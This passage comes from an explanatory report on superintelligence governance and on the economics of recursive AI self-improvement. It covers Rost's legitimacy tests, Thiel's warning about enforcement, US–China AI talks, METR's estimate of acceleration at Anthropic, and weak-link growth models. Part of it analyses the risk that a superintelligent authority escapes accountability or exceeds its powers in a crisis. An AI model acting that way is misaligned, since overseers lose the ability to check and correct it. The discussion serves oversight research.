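| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

His explanation is that existing theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Few citizens understand every decision a central bank makes, but legislators and their economists can judge whether it meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work, but under a superintelligent authority they would all weaken together because they depend on people being able to judge its performance.

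The test of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a perfectly kind superintelligence could still dominate people. Rost's result therefore supports the claim that such rule would be unaccountable, but provides little evidence about whether it would do great harm.

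An obvious objection is that he guarantees the ruler will fail by applying democratic tests to a ruler whose thinking people cannot follow. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that the ruler's failure reveals an assumption political theorists had not noticed. This answers the charge that the tests would reject any institution, but does not fully answer the charge that a ruler defined this way is bound to fail the test of legitimacy.

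People can also check some answers they could not have found themselves. If a superintelligent inspector reports a hidden weapons factory under a hill, human inspectors can dig there. A system limited to such findings would look much more legitimate than one that set tax rates for reasons nobody understood. Rost himself suggests restricting any such role to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another.

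### Could controlling AI create the order people fear?

The investor Peter Thiel gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules before the end of the world. He argued that such a figure could come to power today by promising safety from nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI, and that frightened people would accept a world government that halted science in exchange for peace. He named the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the attitude he feared.

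The argument does not depend on the theology, because its main claim is that a global ban on advanced AI would require global enforcement, which could then be used for anything. Bostrom's freedom tags show that this worry applies to at least some of what has been written about catastrophic risk. Thiel is an odd critic of state surveillance, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and armies, but his argument could still be right.

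The usual reply is that treaties and joint oversight fall far short of world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in most countries, but it cannot levy taxes, command police or remove a government. If a state breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

This reply has considerable historical support. Governments do not easily surrender sovereignty, even when they are terrified. People have feared nuclear war for some eighty years without forming a world state. Bostrom observes that this fear did not even lead the superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons, when doing so would have reduced the danger and saved a great deal of money.

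The same history also shows that treaties are weak when states can leave them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI agreement that any state could leave would pose little danger of tyranny, but it might not stop a determined state from building superintelligence.

Pressure to strengthen such an agreement could grow over time. Training the most advanced AI today takes huge data centres, which are fairly easy to find. But if the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 after five years. Inspectors who began with a few large sites would then have to watch thousands of ordinary ones. Thiel's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a permanent ban than to a limited slowdown while researchers make AI safer.

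Rost identifies other ways a limited authority could expand. Legislatures may give it more tasks because it does the first ones well. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries between tasks can be too vague to enforce. He developed these points for a superintelligent authority, but they apply in a milder form to human institutions.

Safeguards against this have a mixed record. National parliaments in the European Union can object when a proposed law would take over matters that countries could handle themselves. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could legally have kept the proposal, and said it withdrew it because member governments did not support the proposal. For an AI authority, a rule that its powers end automatically unless every region renews them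 would offer better protection than a right to object.

### What governments have actually proposed and agreed

Proposals in 2026 vary greatly in how much power they would create. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence early in the year. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*, an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, argues that global AI governance will be so complex that countries should start on it immediately.

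Amodei's September suggestion of joint oversight by elected governments was more modest. The newsletter Obsolete quotes his qualification on CBS, "I don't know about handing over", and doubts that he would ever accept being fully subordinate to any government or group of governments. It compares him to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to letting governments have a say in their use.

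Joint governance by democracies would divide power among governments that their own voters can remove, which is a real safeguard. But it would leave out China and many other countries. If the group gained a decisive lead over them, billions of people could come under the influence of an authority they had no vote in. Including China would reduce that problem but bring in a government that its people cannot vote out.

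The talks between Washington and Beijing show how far the two powers are from sharing authority. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the key passages from both governments, and neither passage mentions inspections, limits on development or enforcement. The two governments also use different names for the subject, "Super Intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese one.

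In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But VOA notes that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Without a text, nobody can say which operations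 count as major, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

The rivalry continued around the summit. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An incident channel and an unwritten promise would do little to restrain a race, and they give neither government any authority over the other.

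## When does self-improving AI speed up on its own, and is that happening?

If no government restrains the race, the speed of a takeoff will depend largely on how AI research changes as AI systems do more of it. Good assumed that better machines would go on designing better machines. Chalmers saw that an explosion depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a condition that AI companies could check against their own records. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems.

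People use "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. The broadest sense covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and his co-authors ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

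### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, or *A*. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an AI system to a given level of ability. The computing time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* rose roughly 2.5-fold a year.

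Each improvement gives researchers something to build on, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. The elasticity combines these two effects. It is the percentage by which the yearly addition to *A* changes when *A* rises by 1%.

Percentage growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1, stays the same if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in *A* also raises the yearly addition by 1%. For a constant elasticity *e*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power *e* − 1. With an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold rise in *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 10 to the power −0.2, or about 0.63.

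The table assumes that *A* starts out growing fast enough to triple in a year:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in *A* (start = 1) | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

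At an elasticity of 0.8, growth fades, but *A* still rises a thousandfold in under 14 years. At 1.2, each tenfold rise takes 0.63 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them would fit into about four and a half years. Chalmers's example of ever-faster doublings uses the same arithmetic, and this is what economists mean by an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Real elasticities need not stay constant, so growth could accelerate for a while and then fade.

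Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Companies in these industries have had to keep adding researchers just to maintain the same growth. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest elasticities below 1, as long as they leave out the help AI gives its own developers.

### The loop through AI researchers

That help adds a second way for one improvement to speed up the next:

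1. Researchers find a better algorithm, which raises *A*.
2. The company uses it to train a more capable AI system on the same chips.
3. The more capable system helps researchers find further improvements faster.

Cunningham and his co-authors calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities of the second and third steps. They then add the direct effect of one improvement on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% rise in *A* directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%. The loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total is 0.8, and growth fades.

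Suppose AI becomes twice as useful for research, so that every 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by 1%. The loop then contributes 0.8 and the total is 1.2. Growth accelerates, although people may still do much of the research.

So acceleration could begin before AI fully automates research, and might not follow even if AI systems could do everything human researchers do at the same cost. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion doesn't happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research runs short of something that smarter machines can't supply.

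### What could weaken the loop

Human judgment may be one such thing. If AI systems write code very well but choose poor research questions, a company will soon have more code than its people know how to use.

Experiments are probably a more serious limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. If researchers need one day to think of an idea and nine days to test it, an AI system that had the idea instantly would speed them up by only 11%. It could help more by choosing better experiments or by making each one use less computing power. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which nobody knows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes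 in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their findings were inconclusive.

Progress may also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the first process needed no computing power at all, the total would still be 50. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve uses most of the resources.

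A METR experiment from July 2026 found something like this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% gain cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on a problem people had already worked on extensively, so they are only modest evidence about research in general.

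Better algorithms may also need more chips to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, new algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than was available, and capability would not rise again until someone built more data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

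The supply has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That growth could slow for lack of electricity or capital, or because of politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The last limit Cunningham and his co-authors consider is data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies can filter bad text out of their training data only once, but they may be able to keep creating new practice tasks for much longer, and AI could help design them.

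### Faster research without faster everything else

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow, because it requires AI systems that are good at improving algorithms but not necessarily at diplomacy, running a factory or persuading a general. Algorithmic work is relatively easy to check, because a researcher can run the new program and see whether it is faster. Many problems in mathematics and coding are also relatively easy to check, so AI might improve quickly in those fields and slowly in others.

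The model separates narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Better algorithms must keep benefiting broad capabilities for those to accelerate as well. If the total elasticity of the narrow loop is 1.2, it is 0.2 above the dividing line. Broad capabilities then keep accelerating only if the benefit they get from a given percentage gain in *A* shrinks by less than 0.2% for each 1% rise in *A*.

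A narrow acceleration would therefore do much less to help a leader rule the world. But progress in narrow fields could spread to broad ones. For instance, a system built only to improve algorithms might discover how to learn from a few examples, which would help it with almost any job.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

To apply the model to the present, Cunningham and his co-authors split the condition into three terms. Multiplied together, these must exceed 1.

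The first term is the return to research, or how fast *A* has grown compared with how fast research effort has grown. They take *A* to have tripled each year and assume that research effort, meaning researchers and computing power together, has too. The return is therefore 1.

Another term in the formula is the effect of better algorithms on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data from past AI models suggest that tripling the computing power used in training adds about 7 points to the index. The model assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same, which gives a value of 6.5 in the formula's units.

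The remaining term is the effect of capability on research. Almost no data exist on it, so the calculation finds how large it would have to be for AI progress to speed up on its own. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Judging by past experience, research effort must triple for *A* to triple again as fast as before. If tripling *A* adds only 7 points, those 7 points must triple research effort, which is roughly 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

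The estimate of what has actually happened uses a longer interval. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from that time did not show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

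The fourfold figure is very probably too high, as Cunningham and his co-authors say. If the true gain was twofold, the result is about 4% per point. Research depends on experiments as well as staff, so a company's research speeds up by less than its engineers do. Both corrections strengthen the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

But the threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has really grown, and published figures vary widely. The table changes that input and leaves everything else as it was:

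| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training. If it is right, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

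An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times that starting level over the last six. The first ten points would average about 4% each and the last six about 16%, which is above the threshold. This split is invented, but Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is a reasonable argument against claiming that it had begun by mid-2026, but it is a poor basis for predicting when it will begin.

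### The case for expecting acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI takes over AI research completely, the feedback from AI improving AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the kind of system they had in mind, one that could choose research questions, design experiments, and build and test the results without human help.

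Their conclusion is compatible with the 9% estimate, because it concerns a later stage. With people no longer involved, research effort would consist mainly of AI work. If each 1% gain in efficiency gave a company 1% more AI work, the last two terms of the condition would multiply to 1, and the outcome would depend only on the return to research. Cunningham and his co-authors put that return at 1, which is the dividing line between acceleration and fading growth. The data are much too rough to show whether the true value is slightly above or below it.

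Eth and Davidson also answered the worry about experiments by pointing out that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. In the example above, the nine days of testing would become shorter as *A* rose, so a fixed stock of chips would hold research back less than it first seems to. This is true only if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers must test each new idea on the largest models of the day, bigger experiments will use up the computing power saved.

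Software is also only one of the feedback loops that might drive AI progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two others, in which AI could help to design better chips or to produce more of them. Chip production would respond most slowly because it requires building factories. The authors present the paper as a rough research note and have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

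Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues worked out the general condition for this in an April 2026 working paper, which Cunningham and his co-authors drew on. Suppose better training methods and better methods for running AI systems each have an elasticity of 0.7 on their own, so growth in either alone would fade. If each also speeds up progress in the other, with an elasticity of 0.4, then a 1% rise in both raises the rate of improvement in each by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%. Both then accelerate, which an analyst who checked each loop separately would fail to predict.

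Revenue is another link in the loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. This already happens inside companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, thezvi writes that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. But a loop that depends on construction and power stations takes years, and economists separately dispute whether the wider economy could grow fast enough to support it.

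### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence on the actual pace until November 2026, when METR published a study based on unusually close access to Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

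The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true overall speed-up could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

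METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power as an explanation. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2.

These numbers look even more dramatic in the economists' model. Suppose training computing power had been growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together they would add about 17 points a year to the index. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise about thirtyfold a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. Either research has become far more productive, or the index partly measures something else, such as extra practice on the kinds of task it contains. The second possibility deserves a lot of weight. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI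 development amid slowdown calls*, note METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to messier ones.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but without the evidence the public must rely on METR's judgment, and its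 researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

### Why a faster pace might not last

Even if the pace has doubled, the acceleration need not sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power have kept growing, but the condition is about what would happen if they stopped growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Progress can speed up from one year to the next even as each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work goes in. The paper counts this as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues from one system to the next.

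A single jump in productivity could produce a temporary doubling too. Suppose AI tools suddenly double every researcher's output and then never get more useful. If the elasticity is 0.8 and *A* initially grows fast enough to triple in a year, the growth rate doubles at once and then fades, returning to its original level after about 2.3 years. An observer who looked only at the first year might easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

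METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time, which is some evidence against a single jump. But one year is a short period, and new models arrive at irregular intervals. The best test would be whether the pace keeps rising over several generations of models while staff and computing power grow at a constant or slowing rate.

### How much of the research AI does

Individual employees report much larger gains than the index suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

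Taken literally, the second doubling could be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If productivity rises 15% with each point, it doubles in about five points, so the condition would hold if the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. But the figures came from quick polls in a workplace chat program, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If individuals produced 12 times as much useful research while the company's models improved only twice as fast, something else must be limiting the company's progress.

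The more likely explanation is that people overestimate the value of what AI helps them do. METR (2026) pointed out in a May survey that employees may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take may learn no more from them than from the one. Survey answers could also understate AI's value, because questions about speed can miss valuable work that nobody could have attempted without it.

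Counts of code have the same weakness. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that such an increase meant a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times in researchers' productivity, after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. It added that even this could be too high. AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Some researchers might be writing programs for fun. Researchers might also be producing code more than 20 times faster that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their usual work.

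Another measure is the share of AI research that AI leads. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share means little, though the upward trend is more convincing. But AI could lead more of the work without speeding it up, if it takes over the easiest quarter and leaves the tasks that determine how long a project takes.

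AI also seems to be getting better at some research decisions. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 chose better than the researchers about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Choosing well is part of what researchers call taste, but a company can test it only where it can later establish which choice was better.

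Complete projects remain a harder test. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished AI research papers and asked them to do the research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two projects are a tiny sample, and those researchers may have favored their own approach. Still, the outcome fits METR's report that AI works at Anthropic mainly as an assistant and not yet as an independent researcher. The technologist Ramez Naam raised a related objection in September. On his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat even as its models improved elsewhere. If he is right, scores on well-specified tasks are a poor guide to whether AI can speed up its own development. METR's findings on Anthropic's unreleased models appeared after Naam wrote, but they also concern well-specified tasks,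 so they don't resolve his objection.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company has found it hard to decide whether it has reached that threshold, as its reports show.

Anthropic at first relied partly on staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI research was fully automated. The economists' model gives good grounds for that objection.

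In a report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it made the speed-up seem further from the twofold threshold than the private figures supported.

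Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. By then the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Estimates based only on public models may therefore miss the latest part of an acceleration.

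Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, when it said in an amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

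The amendment is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. It records a forecast by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and had a motive to describe its progress as rapid. But Anthropic also had reasons for caution, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. In thezvi's reading of the original prospectus, "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in this.

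METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on the recent trend continuing in the parts of research where AI has so far done worst, and the public evidence on those parts is mostly small trials and redacted paragraphs.

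## Why do many economists doubt that growth will explode?

AI research could speed itself up while the rest of the economy carried on much as before. Economists use "explosive growth" to mean that a country's whole output grows at an ever-increasing rate. Many doubt that this will happen soon, even if AI becomes extremely capable. They argue that an economy depends on thousands of tasks, and that the tasks machines do worst will limit total output however well machines do the rest.

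### Two per cent a year

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In that time the country adopted electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of them changed the long-run rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which equations are worth solving, even when a computer can solve a huge set of them in an instant.

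Perhaps each new technology only kept growth from slowing down. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found evidence for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. AI may be just the latest great idea, enough to maintain 2% growth for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible in slides for a May 2026 talk.

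Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the slowdown has already happened. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that total factor productivity growth, meaning the output growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain, averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. He argues that electricity, running water and the car transformed daily life on a scale that no later invention could match. After 1970, growth in income per person slowed less than productivity growth, partly because many more women took paid jobs.

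### The weak-link formula

The weak-link argument gives a reason to expect slow growth even if the past is a poor guide to a technology that can think. A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot easily replace it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named his 1993 theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

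How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people use more of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is one half, they use only 0.5% more, so they spend a smaller share of their money on the task that became cheaper.

Even if AI eliminated half the cost of a training run, the same budget would cover only twice as many runs. The same arithmetic applies to an economy where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If tasks that make up a share *s* of total cost become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). For any other elasticity σ below 1, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

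| Share made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

If the elasticity is one half, free and unlimited software would therefore make the country about 2% richer. The gains are also one-off and would take time to arrive. Spread over 30 years, a doubling of output adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, and a tenfold increase adds about 8.

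If the elasticity is 1 or more, the ceiling disappears, and a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite. Much of the dispute is therefore about the elasticity's value. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They cite an estimate of about 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, from a review of many earlier studies, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by moving a task from a worker to a machine.

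The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers had become cheap and spread almost everywhere. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them as prices fell. This is good evidence about past computers, but a machine that can do any job a person can do might replace other inputs much more easily.

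The formula also understates the gains because it assumes that the workers and equipment freed by automation do not move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved and were just as productive there, the power in the formula would be 1/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.3, making a third of the economy infinitely productive would then raise output by nearly 80% instead of less than 20%. Office workers cannot all become electricians or nurses overnight, so the true figure should lie between these two and rise as people retrain.

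### Bottlenecks and tests for a singularity

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They drew on Baumol's cost disease. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their products became cheaper and took up a smaller share of total spending. Sectors that improved slowly, such as care and education, made up a growing share of the economy and lowered the average growth rate. In the same way, automation could continue for a very long time without growth accelerating. But the economists also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

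In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus worked out which changes should appear in economic statistics before such an explosion. If information technology could replace most other inputs, productivity growth would speed up, spending would shift towards information, and the share of national income going to the owners of capital instead of to workers would climb towards 100%. Most of his tests for these signs came out negative. Where trends did point towards a singularity, they were slow enough to put it about a century away.

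Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough update. The falling income share of computers still counts against a singularity, while capital's share of business income points towards one, having risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. But a test based on slow trends would give little warning of a sudden change, and both series mostly cover the years before companies began to spend heavily on AI chips. A steady rise in the income share of computers would be an early sign that the weak-link economists were wrong about the elasticity.

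### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to replace theoretical possibilities with measurements. They pictured the economy as a fixed set of essential tasks, with firms using either people or machines for each one, whichever cost less. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, their calculation runs roughly like this:

1. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year. A standard measure of how productive labour had become grew by 2.3% a year.
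2. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. On its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.
3. As machines took over, workers could concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would raise the labour measure by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year, slightly more than its actual growth. So people barely improved at the individual tasks they kept, and other sources of productivity added almost nothing.
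4. Nearly all the growth must therefore have come from machines improving at the tasks they already did. Capital accounts for about 35% of costs, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

In this account, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm replaces a clerk with software when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing on the first day. The gains come later, because the software gets cheaper and better every year, whereas a clerk in 2023 is not much faster at adding up columns by hand than a clerk in 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving.

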